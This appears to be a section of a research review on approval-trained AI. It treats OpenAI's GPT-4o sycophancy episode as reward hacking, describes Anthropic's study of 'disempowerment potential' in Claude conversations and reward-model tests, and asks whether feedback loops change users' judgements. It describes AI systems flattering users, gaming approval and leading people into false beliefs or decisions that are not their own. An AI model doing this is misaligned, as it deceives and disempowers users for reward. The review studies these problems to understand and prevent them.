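The episode looks more like reward hacking than a tampering equilibrium. The update was fully available for only a few days, and neither account describes users' standards changing or a new round of training on their reactions. The thumbs ratings probably reflected users' existing preference for agreement. It is also uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish results for the same update without the thumbs signal.

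OpenAI's response included sycophancy tests before release and a commitment to block launches over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which might reduce the reward for momentary flattery. But this could create the problem in Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice, whose assistant raised her future satisfaction by soothing her health worries.

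### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for a link between approval and harm in ordinary use. They used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or let the AI make personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

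To study approval, the researchers classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

The pattern changed when there were signs that harm had actually occurred. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they appeared to have taken on judgements that weren't their own or acted against their values. Some of the users in this second group had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". People can give a reply a low rating if they recognise its harm, but someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may be grateful for the reply.

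These comparisons are limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better reply. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. A drifting feedback loop would produce such a rise, but so could a change in which users give feedback or a greater willingness to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

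They also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used best-of-N sampling with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection didn't much change the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore didn't strongly favour these replies, as the users' ratings might suggest it would, but it didn't discourage them either.

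Asking users a different question might produce better labels. In *LLMs as Oracles*, users who gave their immediate preference, the only kind a thumbs button records, favoured a model's original replies over those of a version retrained with DPO. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version more often, though not by a clear majority.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems go through the full loop in everyday use. Williams and colleagues note that developers commonly deploy a recommender, collect users' reactions and retrain on them. Williams and colleagues also cite Carroll and colleagues (2022) and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) as evidence that recommenders can learn to influence users in problematic ways to get better feedback.

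Both studies relied on simulated users, as did Krueger and colleagues' news experiment. They support the claim that training will exploit a user's changeable preferences, but the researchers had to decide how changeable those preferences were. Records from real platforms are hard to interpret because when someone watches more and more videos on one topic, the feed may have created the interest or merely discovered it. To tell which, researchers would need to compare similar people who received different recommendations.

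### The missing link

All three kinds of evidence show that people's immediate approval can favour replies that mislead or harm them. The simulated training and Meta's live test also show that optimising for approval produces behaviour that wins it easily. There is much less evidence on whether a policy changes the people who judge it, and none on what happens when their changed judgements are used in training.

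| Evidence | Did feedback shape the policy? | Did the policy change people's later judgements? | Did changed judgements train the next policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Yes, over several rounds | No, the simulated users' standards were fixed | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes, in one round | Not measured | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | No training | Some attitudes changed, but ratings of helpfulness didn't rise | No |
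| Shi and colleagues | No training | Yes, about whom to confide in | No |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |
| GPT-4o update | Yes, according to OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported |

To run an end-to-end test, researchers would have to follow the same labellers through several rounds, retrain the reward model on their latest judgements each time, and include a similar group who never saw the policy's replies. Williams and colleagues decided against repeated training with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to harmful replies. Researchers could avoid much of the ethical problem by studying a harmless trait, such as a writing style, and measuring whether exposure made labellers prefer it.
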